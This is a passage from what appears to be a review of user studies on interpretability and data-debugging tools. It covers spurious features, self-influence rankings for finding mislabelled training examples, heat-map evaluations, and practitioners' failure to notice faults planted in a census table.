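They then examined 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, an openly documented language model. Features for maths and lists in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because a set of maths answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character. It sometimes used the phrase even for coding questions.

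Jiang and colleagues ran no user study. They chose and interpreted the feature pairs themselves, and more than 60,000 labelled features give nearly two billion possible pairs. Other work uses a language model for part of the judgement. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses in safety data, and uses GPT-4o to rate each feature's relevance to safety.

### Reading a candidate and deciding whether it is a defect

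With all of these tools, a person has to correctly identify the feature a candidate shows and then decide whether the model should be using it.

In the slice-discovery study, people often misread the candidates. Three students described each slice from Domino and PlaneSpot. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the slices, and all different for 30%. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of a slice's 20 photographs were no more reliable. They were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices.

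Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tools pick out errors. Suppose a dataset has 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences and the model misses the giraffe in 60 of them, or 30%, which is also its miss rate for giraffes in general. A tool that looks for errors might fill a slice with 20 of those 60. Anyone who saw that slice would wrongly conclude that fences cause the errors.

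A set of images can also share too many features for a person to tell which one matters. One method in the 2023 study by Casper and colleagues searches for natural photographs that fool a classifier when pasted into other images. For a pair of similar dog breeds, it returned photographs with brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. The researchers could not tell by looking which of these features fooled the classifier.

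An engineer can catch mistakes like these by testing the hypothesis on new images or by editing one feature at a time. Some of the students asked for a way to check their descriptions against more photographs.

Tests of this kind can't settle whether a feature is spurious, and *UNMASK* doesn't have a person make that judgment. Its list of ten "spurious" features for a classifier of toxic comments includes names of racial and religious groups, which shouldn't make a comment toxic. It also includes insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are part of what makes a comment toxic and had the largest effect of all. Both kinds of feature passed the same statistical and editing tests. *UNMASK* recognises this distinction for film reviews, where it describes words expressing sentiment as what the task measures. A developer who trained the toxicity classifier to ignore every feature on the list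 could make it worse at detecting toxic comments.

Whether a behavior is a defect sometimes depends on what the developers wanted. Tulu-3's "I hope it is correct" came from a formatting instruction that the developers gave to the model that wrote the training answers, although the phrase looks like an accident. Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear whether Tulu-3 was supposed to learn the phrase, so an auditor would have to ask the developers.

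## Finding wrong labels in training data

A wrong label is a fault in one training example, such as an X-ray of a healthy knee labelled "severe". Someone who looks at the X-ray and its label can often see the mistake without an explanation of the model. The hard part is finding that X-ray among thousands of others, so a list of the examples most worth checking is likely to help more than a heat map.

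### Heat maps barely change with the label

In a 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog photographs and trained a classifier on the result. They compared its heat maps of the mislabelled photographs with those from a classifier trained on the correct labels. On the SSIM scale, where identical maps score 1, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the attribution methods tested. Maps with scores near 0.73 could show some trace of the wrong label, but a reviewer would have only one of the two maps. In the paper's user study, participants rejected a model trained on random labels mainly because its predictions were wrong.

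*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* tested a more extreme case. Its 43 participants chose between two detectors of buses and trains, one trained on correct labels and the other on data in which every object labeled "bus or train" was really a car, van or truck. People without explanations picked the better model for a given image 67.8% of the time. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps only during practice scored 80.0%, and those who had the maps during both practice and the test scored 48.9%, but neither difference passed the study's threshold for significance. With about six people per condition, the study could have missed a useful effect. The maps also help little with repairing the labels, since none of them identifies a training image to relabel.

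### Influence and self-influence

Training-point ranking suits the task better because its output is a list of examples. To look for wrong labels, researchers usually apply the influence formula to a training example and itself, instead of to a training example and a test image. They call the result self-influence:

self-influence(z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Dividing this by the number of training examples estimates how much the model's error on z would rise if it were retrained without z. The error would hardly change for a typical knee with the right label, because the training data contains many similar knees with the same label. Few knees similar to a healthy knee labelled "severe" share that label, so if the model reproduces it, this is probably because the model was trained on that example.

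*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) derives the formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights and adds up the input's features. Self-influence is then (1 − p)² × xᵀH⁻¹x, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label and x is the list of features. The second factor is large when few other training examples resemble x. The table ranks five invented X-rays by self-influence, alongside the ordinary training loss, −ln p, for comparison.

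| Training X-ray | p | Training loss | Unusualness (xᵀH⁻¹x) | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual knee, wrong label | 0.60 | 0.51 | 12 | 1.92 |
| Typical knee, wrong label | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2 | 1.62 |
| Knee with a metal implant, right label | 0.70 | 0.36 | 12 | 1.08 |
| Borderline knee, right label | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Typical knee, right label | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.005 |

A reviewer with time to check only two X-rays would find both wrong labels by choosing the two with the highest self-influence. A reviewer who chose by highest training loss would check the borderline knee second and miss the unusual knee, whose wrong label the model has partly memorised. But self-influence also tends to be high for rare images with correct labels. If the model had given the implant knee's label a probability of 0.5, that X-ray would have a self-influence of 3.0 and rank first.

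### Tests with simulated reviewers

Most of the evidence for these rankings involves no people. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails, flipped a random 10% of the "spam" and "not spam" labels, and trained a logistic regression model. A program then checked the emails in ranked order and corrected every flipped label it reached. Ranking by self-influence repaired the data with fewer checks than ranking by training loss, and both did better than checking at random. The result held up over 40 repetitions, but the simulation assumed that a reviewer would recognise every wrong label they checked.

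Adebayo and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in the appendix to their 2020 paper. They ranked the training photographs by self-influence and had to go through an average of 11% of them, or about 950 of 8,600, to reach a mislabelled example. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, as in their main experiment, a perfect ranking would average about 5% and a random order about 50%. The 11% estimate is rough because it comes from only 50 examples, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, and the researchers called for much more testing.

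*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, a method that avoids the matrix H by using copies of the model saved during training. For each copy, TracIn squares the length of the example's gradient ∇L(z) and multiplies it by the size of the training step. It then adds up the results across copies. To test the method, the researchers mislabeled 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, giving each the wrong label that a trained model scored highest. The first 20% of TracIn's list contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than half for influence functions restricted to the network's last layer.

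That comparison did not include ranking by loss, and part of TracIn's success may come from using saved copies of the network. The finished network's predictions matched 99.6% of the training labels, so it had learned at least 96% of the wrong ones, and few of those had a high loss. Earlier copies would have learned fewer wrong labels, so averaging the loss over the same copies would be a fairer baseline than using the finished network's loss alone.

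Results on medical images look weaker. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) lists the ten training images that contributed most to a model's wrong answer. For a handwritten digit, all ten had flipped labels. For a medical scan, three did. The paper considers this significant because only 20% of the training labels were flipped, but ten images picked at random would include three or more flipped labels about a third of the time. Some of the other scans had odd patterns or artefacts, much like the implant knee in the example.

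### Sorting by loss on examples the model has not seen

Training loss is a weak baseline for finding wrong labels when a model can memorise its data. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) notes that models trained with standard losses tend to fit the wrong labels, which makes those labels harder to detect. It proposes giving less weight in training to examples whose labels have low probability under the model.

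A simpler remedy is to measure the loss on examples that the model did not train on. Developers can split the training set into, say, five parts, train on four, compute the loss on the fifth, and repeat until they have a loss for every example. This method is closely related to self-influence, which estimates how much the error on an example would rise if the model had not trained on it. Splitting the data measures the error on held-out examples directly, but requires training several models.

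Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned a pre-trained language model and sorted held-out texts by loss. This method found label errors more accurately than earlier, more complex detectors, including in film and product reviews where crowd workers checked the results. On a set of tweets, adding one of those detectors to the same language model made little or no difference, so the quality of the model seems to have mattered more than the ranking formula.

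The group also found that randomly flipped labels are easier to detect than real annotation mistakes. In the tweets, flipped labels had high, distinctive losses, whereas the losses for human annotators' mistakes overlapped much more with those for correct labels. People make mistakes on particular kinds of input, and a model can learn the pattern. Koh and Liang's experiment used random flips, so both of their rankings would probably perform worse on real data.

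### When people check the list

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had people look for natural errors in ten well-known datasets. They studied test sets where these existed, but the same method works on training data. It is called confident learning, and it uses only the model's predictions:

1. Compute each example's class probabilities with a model that did not train on that example.
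2. Estimate how many labels are wrong from how the predictions and the recorded labels disagree.
3. Flag that many examples, starting with those where the recorded label's probability falls furthest below that of the best alternative.

Five crowd workers saw each flagged example and chose between the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. The researchers counted the label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, 51% of the flags were confirmed errors, but the share varied widely:

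| Dataset | Flags checked | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 15% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 275 | 20% |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 5,440 | 54% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 1,310 | 55% |
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 | 73% |
| Sound clips (AudioSet) | 307 | 90% |

Some of these figures are too high because the rule also counts examples on which the workers disagreed. In the film reviews, they disagreed on 552 of the 725 examples counted as errors. Chong and colleagues also found that some workers had answered too fast to have read the reviews, and had the same reviews checked again with stricter controls. The share of errors fell to 41% for film reviews and 51% for Amazon reviews.

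For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues also asked experts to examine 934 flagged photographs and 1,000 unflagged ones. The experts found fault with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the others. For many of these photographs, both the recorded label and the model's suggestion were correct. Without those photographs, the figures are 28% and 7%. The experts were therefore more likely to find a faulty label among the flagged photographs, but because the method had flagged only about a tenth of all the photographs, it missed most of the faulty labels.

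*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested a simple ranking. It averaged the confidence of 66 classifiers in each ImageNet label and selected about the lowest-ranked 4% of the photographs. A separate human relabelling of the whole set found that 58% of these had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% overall. However, few developers have 66 classifiers, and the two existing relabellings of ImageNet disagree on whether the original label is right for 14% of the photographs.

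People have also checked an influence ranking. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, studied data in which annotators had marked the more helpful of two chatbot answers. The researchers suspected that annotators often chose the longer answer regardless of quality. If many annotators do this, a model trained on their choices learns to do it too, so its loss on those choices may be too low to reveal them. The researchers therefore collected trusted examples in which the better answer was short, and looked for training examples that increased the model's error on these.

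In a survey, people judged 47 of the 100 highest-ranked labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. This is good evidence that the ranking works on real data, but the survey did not include the 100 labels in which the model had least confidence. The researchers compared influence with the model's confidence only on planted flips. Influence had an AUC of 0.80 for detecting the length bias in that test, against about 0.6 for confidence and the other scoring methods. However, influence had the advantage of trusted examples, which the confidence score does not use. When the trusted examples came from a different dataset, the AUC for influence fell to 0.62.

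No published experiment seems to have given people both an influence ranking and a loss ranking of the same data and counted the wrong labels they caught with each. The evidence for using influence rather than simply sorting by loss therefore comes from simulated reviewers and planted errors.

An explanation might still help once a label is on the list, by showing the reviewer why it looks suspicious. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that pairs each suspect example with the training example that most supports flagging it. A reviewer might see a knee labelled "severe" beside a similar one labelled "healthy", and can correct either, since a wrong label on the second may have caused the flag. Standard influence estimates proved too unstable for choosing the second example, so the tool replaces the Hessian in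 them with a more stable approximation based on the network's top layer.

Real reviewers also miss errors that a simulated one would catch. In part of Guo's study, one person judged labels without seeing any model's output. On images with known answers, this person missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but rejected no correct ones. Guo also tried two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as reviewers, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On ImageNet photographs that classifiers had got wrong, the two models caught 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of their rejections were correct. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the models caught only one of the 14 wrong labels the human reviewer found.

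## Data scientists looking for errors planted in a table

A wrong label affects one example, but a fault in a table can affect a whole column, for instance when someone fills in missing values badly or enters the same category under three names. Plots of a model's behaviour should reveal some of these faults. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether working data scientists notice them.

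### Six problems in one exercise

The researchers interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They then built six common problems into an exercise that used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

The eleven practitioners who took part had been in their current jobs for an average of two years. Each got a notebook with the data, a trained model and an explanation tool, plus a printed tutorial. Six used an additive model (GAM), and five used SHAP with a model made of decision trees. Both models were about 90% accurate on test data. After exploring freely, the participants answered ten questions, six of them about the problems below.

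| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced by the average, 38, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate types of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant columns | Education recorded once as a category and again as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bins | Weekly working hours grouped into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
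| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A request to improve the model using explanations of 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, though the counts in the table give 2.6. This average overstates how well participants read the plots, because 18 of the 29 detections were of the last two problems. Those two are not faults in the columns, and people can recognise them by thinking about the question. The other 11 detections, out of a possible 44, were of the four faults in the columns, so the average participant found one of the four.

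The scoring was also generous. Participants got credit if their answer to the relevant question mentioned any confusion, any suspicion or a need for more testing. For the column faults, the question named the column, whereas someone checking a table at work would first have to decide which column to look at.

### The spike at age 38

Data scientists often fill gaps in a column with its average. This misleads a model when one class has more gaps than the other. Suppose 1,000 people in the table really are 38, 350 of them high earners, and the researchers change the ages of 1,000 other high earners to 38. Now 1,350 of the 2,000 people listed as 38 are high earners, which raises the share from 35% to about 68%. The shares at 37 and 39 are still close to 35%. A model trained on this table learns that being 38 is a strong sign of a high income, and it will overestimate the incomes of people who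 really are 38.

On a plot of age against predicted income, the fault appears as a sharp spike. This spike should look suspicious, because people's earnings don't normally jump for one year and then fall back.

Four of the eleven participants questioned it. One of the others, who was using the additive model, said that age 38 had the strongest positive influence and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared averages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP, concluded "All's good!" and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the averages came from the same altered table that the model was trained on, so they could only confirm that the model matched the table. Counting the people at each age would have been a better check, because far too many were 38.

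The eleven practitioners had to work out for themselves that the spike was an error, unlike the participants in Chen and colleagues' census experiment, who had practised on this fault.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Average confidence fell below 5 only on the question about the 20 misclassified people.

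Two participants, by contrast, made little use of the tools. One of them noticed that the plots had different scales. Many others missed this and misjudged how much each feature had contributed to a prediction.

This first study had no group working without a tool and no clean table, so it can't show whether the plots helped or hindered people, or how often they would have suspected a normal curve. The sample is also very small. If 4 of 11 people notice a fault, the true rate among similar practitioners could plausibly be from 11% to 69%.

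### A survey with rearranged explanations

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same table and models. Respondents saw pictures of the plots and of some standard data checks, but could not explore the data themselves. About half saw plots from the additive model and the rest saw those from SHAP.

About half of each of these groups saw fake explanations. The researchers had rearranged the feature names in the charts of overall importance and in the explanations of individual predictions, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

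The table shows which differences were statistically significant.

| Measure | Additive model compared with SHAP | Rearranged names compared with correct names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the plots | Higher | No difference |
| Confidence in understanding the plots | Higher | No difference |
| Mental effort | Lower | No difference |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
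| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower, but only with rearranged names | Lower |
| Suspicions voiced about the data, model or tool | No difference | No difference |
| Readiness to deploy the model | No difference | No difference |

Some of these results favour the tools. People read the additive model's plots more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's. They also had less confidence in a model that seemed to rely on odd features, especially when using the additive model, so they were paying some attention to what the charts showed. As expected, rearranging the names didn't affect reading accuracy, because the questions asked what the chart showed, such as which feature ranked third.

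However, respondents who saw the rearranged charts found the explanations just as reasonable as the other respondents did. Few people in any group wrote down a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. One respondent who saw a rearranged SHAP chart said it made "actual sense" that education, full-time work, marriage and being white indicated a high income. Almost any feature in a census table is plausibly connected to income, so people can easily find a story that fits the chart.

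The drop in confidence also had no measurable effect on whether respondents considered the model ready to deploy. Across the survey, 18.3% gave it a low rating for readiness and 14.2% were neutral, which leaves about two-thirds who considered it ready. Some of those who gave low ratings had noticed the fault. One asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Others wanted to see more test results. The ratings had no consequences. Every respondent also judged a model trained on the faulty table, so the survey doesn't show whether they would have rated a sound model any higher.

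Part of the problem was that most respondents didn't know what the plots measured. Both tools give their scores in log-odds, where a score of 0.7 means that a feature roughly doubles the odds of a high income. Only 5.6% of respondents accurately described the score axis for explanations of individual predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half did not understand the axes at all, and many of these thought the scores were the model's predictions or the recorded labels. A person can see a spike without knowing the units, but anyone who mistakes a score for a prediction will have trouble judging how much the spike matters.

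More experienced respondents read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Experience was only weakly correlated with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27), although Kaur and colleagues describe the relationship as strong. It accounts for about 3% of the variation in the first rating and 7% in the second. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags.

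### The same table with a control group

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added the missing comparison with people who had no explanation tool. They gave 119 practitioners the income table with two of its faults, the replaced ages and the redundant education columns, and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and model. One group had only an ordinary notebook. Two groups had ready-made plots, one from an additive model and the other from SHAP. The last two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let users filter the data or change a person's details and see the new prediction.

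| Group | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used, out of 5 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59.2% |
| Additive model's plots | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44.2% |
| SHAP's plots | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 41.7% |

The group without a tool took at least four times as long as any other group and got about 17 percentage points more of the answers right. The researchers explain this with bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time and attention and so settle for an answer that seems good enough. For one question, for example, participants had to say what the model had predicted for a particular person. The model had predicted a high income, because the positive contributions added up to more than the negative ones. But the chart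 showed a large negative bar for the intercept, the model's starting score before it considers any features, and a hurried reader might conclude from this bar that the model had predicted a low income.

The results fit this explanation, but they also fit guessing. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two of them as correct, so a person choosing at random would score 40% on average. All four groups with tools scored between 40.9% and 44.2%. The researchers also point out that these groups often chose options designed to seem plausible. They did so 60% of the time, but so would people choosing at random, because three of the five options were designed that way. Participants received $25 regardless of how well they did, so those whose task looked quick had little reason to slow down.

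The control group also had access to some explanations. Its hints included code for calculating which features mattered most, and the hint for the question about the individual's prediction contained the same kind of chart that the other groups saw automatically. The experiment therefore mainly compares people who had to work for an explanation with people who were given one. Hints alone can't account for the difference, because the groups with interactive tools used just as many and still scored around 41%. Members of the control group were also much more likely to read documentation and write their own code, which may be why they understood the model better.

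This is good evidence that ready-made plots can lead practitioners to do less work and learn less about a model, but less direct evidence about finding faults, since none of the five questions was about faults. Participants separately rated how likely the table was to contain missing values or redundant columns. Those who suspected errors tended to answer the main questions more accurately, although the correlation was modest (0.30) and doesn't show whether either caused the other.

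Experience with explanation tools helped only a little in this experiment. People who had used them for more hours were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that a chart made most obvious, but no less likely to settle for a plausible answer in general.

### How practitioners search when the steps are not fixed

In these experiments, the researchers chose the tool and wrote the questions, but practitioners at work have to decide what to check and whom to ask. *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology carried out with ING Bank, looked at more of this context. It followed the 2020 design, with interviews and then a hands-on session in which ten people used SHAP or an additive model.

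Some of Baghele's participants said they would need to consult other stakeholders before they could fully understand and trust an explanation. A colleague who knows how the company collected the data might immediately recognise a fault like the spike at 38, but the eleven practitioners in the 2020 study had no such colleague to ask.

Baghele also found that unclear plots led people to rely on intuition and to become suspicious of the explanations, the data and the model. In the 2020 study, however, many people who were confused by a plot still trusted it. Confusion can evidently lead to either suspicion or continued trust, and a small qualitative study can't show which is more common. People in the 2020 survey read additive models more accurately than SHAP, but practitioners may know SHAP better, as Baghele's participants did.

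Developers of image models also vary in how they search. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) started from the premise that researchers often present explanations as obvious debugging tools without knowing which kinds help at which stage. They used a formative study and a co-creation process to examine how practitioners interact with explanations. Practitioners combined visual and textual explanations and followed no standard order, sometimes making specific queries and sometimes exploring. An experiment that gives everyone one type of plot may therefore underestimate what people can find when one explanation prompts them to look for another. It may also overestimate what they can find, because the researchers' questions have already directed them to the right column.

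Balayn and colleagues recommend interactive interfaces that offer several kinds of explanation and guide the user through them. One of the eleven practitioners in the 2020 study wanted something similar, and said it was hard to evaluate a tool's output without starting with a hypothesis. The 2024 experiment suggests that interactivity alone isn't enough. Participants who used the two interactive tools described them as stressful and burdensome, and did no better than those with static plots. Neither tool gave guidance on which checks to make, such as counting the rows at each age when a curve spikes.

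Another possible remedy is training, which *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) recommends for developers who handle failures in image models. Training would probably have to cover more than how to read a plot, because most participants in both of the 2020 studies could not say what the scores meant, even after a tutorial that explained them.

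## Why people judged models by their predictions

Reviewers who get little from an explanation can still judge a model by its answers. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues concluded that their 54 participants judged image classifiers mainly by the predicted labels, even when heat maps were shown. The paper's figures support this conclusion for three of its four faulty models, but not for the one that relied on image backgrounds.

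### Fifty-four quality testers

The researchers recruited participants through a North American university's mailing list, and more than 80% said they had some experience with machine learning. After reading a short guide to the ten dog breeds, these "quality testers" saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the model's prediction and a heat map for each. They rated the model's readiness for sale from 1 to 5, and either picked one of four prepared reasons for their rating or wrote their own.

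The heat maps came from Gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Participants judged five cases:

- a sound model
- a model trained on random labels
- a model whose last layer the researchers had reset to random values
- the sound model again, but with breeds it had never learned
- a model that had learned each breed against its own background, tested on pictures with the same backgrounds

Participants firmly rejected the model with random labels and the one with the reset layer, and they didn't recommend the model tested on unknown breeds. The mean rating for the model with random labels was 1.31 with SmoothGrad and 1.94 with Integrated Gradients. In all three cases, participants mostly cited the model's wrong labels as their reason.

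Judging those models by their predictions was sensible. A model that guesses among ten breeds labels any one dog correctly a tenth of the time, so the chance of four correct labels on one screen is 1 in 10,000. When a dog's breed isn't among the ten, the label is always wrong. Anyone who recognised the dogs could reject these models from their labels alone, which were clearer evidence than any heat map.

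The model that relied on backgrounds predicted labels that looked right, so participants had no reason to reject it based on those labels. Its ratings were more spread out, and most participants explained their rating by saying that the heat map had not highlighted what they expected, rather than by citing the model's predictions.

### How much the heat maps mattered

The paper's appendix gives mean ratings, which show the influence of the maps more clearly than the medians in the main text:

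| Heat map | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

With Gradient and SmoothGrad, people rated the defective model at least 1.5 points lower than the sound one. The paper tests only the differences between types of map, but with 54 participants, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. With Integrated Gradients, people rated the defective model slightly higher.

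People rated the same sound model about a point lower when they saw Integrated Gradients maps instead of Gradient maps, so they weren't ignoring the maps. Plausibly, they checked the labels first and gave the maps more weight when the labels looked right.

It is unclear why Integrated Gradients did so badly. Nguyen and colleagues dropped it from their study after a pilot because its maps were too noisy to be useful, but they dropped Gradient for the same reason. The way the maps were displayed may have contributed. The instructions in the 2020 study described two styles of map. One showed important parts in white, and the other used red dots for evidence in favour of a breed and blue dots for evidence against it. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) examines how such choices affect the way people read a map, and notes that most studies keep the display fixed.

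No group saw only the predictions, so part of the defective model's low rating may have come from the pictures themselves, in which the researchers had placed the dogs on new backgrounds. Sixt and colleagues say similar pictures look artificial and make people suspect the background. Some participants might have given a low rating to a model tested on Chihuahuas in the sky whatever the heat map looked like. But suspicion of the pictures can't easily explain why the same model scored 3.05 with one kind of map and 1.98 with another.

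Adebayo and colleagues also warn that people may have relied on labels because they knew about dogs. The researchers had chosen breeds they knew themselves. An engineer who can't grade arthritis would have trouble spotting a wrong grade, and might pay more attention to the heat map.

People often judge AI systems by their answers in other settings too. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated systems that look for people near railway tracks. When they explained their ratings, they mentioned correct detections and misses most often.

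### What people can learn from outputs

Outputs can reveal a model's certainty and biases as well as its wrong labels. In the block-animal study by Sixt and colleagues, the control group saw images in five columns, from "very certain" of one animal through "unsure" to "very certain" of the other. In their written answers, 51 of them used the model's certainty as evidence. Overall, the control group did about as well as people who saw counterfactuals. The researchers also mention that Twitter users discovered, without any explanation tool, that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people.

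The dataset gave the grid an advantage, though, because the model used every attribute that went with one animal more than the other, and the attributes it was supposed to ignore varied independently. People could therefore get the right answers just by noticing which attributes changed from column to column. A grid of knee X-rays would show both hospital tags and badly damaged joints at the "severe" end, so the engineer still wouldn't know which of the two the model was using.

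Many participants also expected a rule without exceptions. One argued, "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color", using the animals' invented names. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, because colour only made one animal more likely. 38 people also expected an explanation to highlight all of a relevant feature in every image. A reviewer with that expectation could dismiss a real defect because a few heat maps didn't show it.

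### Heat maps against similar images

Nguyen and colleagues included a control that helps show what people learn from a heat map. Everyone saw the classifier's label and confidence score. One group also saw maps from software that highlights the most conspicuous object in a picture and uses no information about the classifier. Another group saw maps from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that makes the classifier most confident. The table shows how often people correctly accepted or rejected the label.

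| Additional information | Broad collection of images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On the broad collection, the maps that depended on the classifier were not significantly better than the map that didn't. The researchers noticed that heat maps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong, which gives people little help in deciding whether to accept the label.

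These averages give heavy weight to difficult images, including some altered to fool the classifier. For ordinary photographs from the broad collection, the researchers estimated that people would be right 84.8% of the time with only the label and confidence score, and up to 88.8% with a heat map. But the map of the conspicuous object also helped, so the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object.

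Similar images can help in a different way. In one example, the classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet. The person is shown three real lorikeets next to it, and can see that the bee-eater lacks their blue and orange pattern, so the label is wrong. A heat map that covers the bird doesn't allow this comparison. Researchers who knew the methods well also did better with similar images than with Grad-CAM (76.7% against 68.0%), though there were only 11 of them.

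For dog breeds, the benefit of similar images depended on whether the photographs had been altered. On ordinary photographs, people shown similar images were 82.9% accurate, slightly better than the automatic confidence rule at 81.1%. On altered ones, the similar images often showed a breed almost identical to the real one, such as a Gordon setter for a Bernese mountain dog, and lay people couldn't tell the two apart.

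*PCNN* (2023) addressed this problem by showing similar images from several likely classes, not just the predicted one. In a test with bird species, people rejected 49% of wrong labels, compared with 22% when they saw images from only the predicted class. They also rejected more correct labels, 20% compared with 9%. Their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, measured by d′, rose from about 0.58 to 0.82, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the extra rejections.

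These gains came from checking individual labels, which would do little to expose the knee model, whose labels are mostly right.

### Heat maps designed to give away the answer

If heat maps fail because they describe the model badly, a perfect one should help. Im, Andreas and Zhou tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* by adding an artificial "oracle" map to a task in which people chose between two bus-and-train detectors. When a detector predicted "present", the oracle highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular patch if the image had none, and when it predicted "absent", the oracle highlighted some other object. If both detectors made the same prediction, the highlight was brighter for the more confident one. Anyone who worked out these rules could answer every question about individual images correctly.

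People scored 67.8% without explanations, 72.2% when they saw the oracle only during practice, and 75.6% when they had it throughout. Neither improvement was significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a benefit. The confidence intervals suggest that having the oracle throughout could have raised accuracy by as much as 21 points or lowered it by as much as 5.

The researchers also didn't tell participants the rules, and people interpreted the maps in very different ways. One thought a detector responded to "long horizontal smears". The study therefore shows that people can fail to read a map that contains the answer, but not that they would fail with an explanation they understood.

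The oracle maps may have helped people describe the models. One detector mistook cars for buses and trains. This was mentioned by 5 of the 12 people with oracle maps, compared with 1 of 6 without explanations and 3 of 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a detector's output. In the examples they saw, blurring didn't change the output if it was originally "absent". Five of the six people without explanations described this simple pattern, but only 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance and suggests that heat maps can distract people from patterns visible in the predictions alone.

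Some participants with heat maps still relied on the predictions. One, who had seen Grad-CAM maps during practice, chose between the detectors using "A simple count of correctly classified images by both models".

### Four possible causes

The simplest explanation is that a wrong label is a better cue than a strange heat map. This is enough to explain the results for the three models in the 2020 study that gave wrong answers. Müller's (2024) broader review, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, is consistent with this. It covered 68 user studies of heat maps and found that benefits, null results and harm were all common. In tasks about understanding the AI, the benefits were usually limited to cases where its prediction was wrong. A model that relies on a hospital tag mostly gives right answers, so heat maps may be least useful for such models, even though their flaws are harder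 to detect from predictions alone.

Another possible cause is that heat maps show which part of an image a model uses, but not what it uses in that part. Colin and colleagues suggested this to explain why the maps failed with the two kinds of fox. They also tested whether the maps were too complicated, measuring complexity by the size of the compressed image file, and found that this didn't explain the failure. Their suggestion fits the 2020 study less well, because a highlighted sky is clearly separate from the dog.

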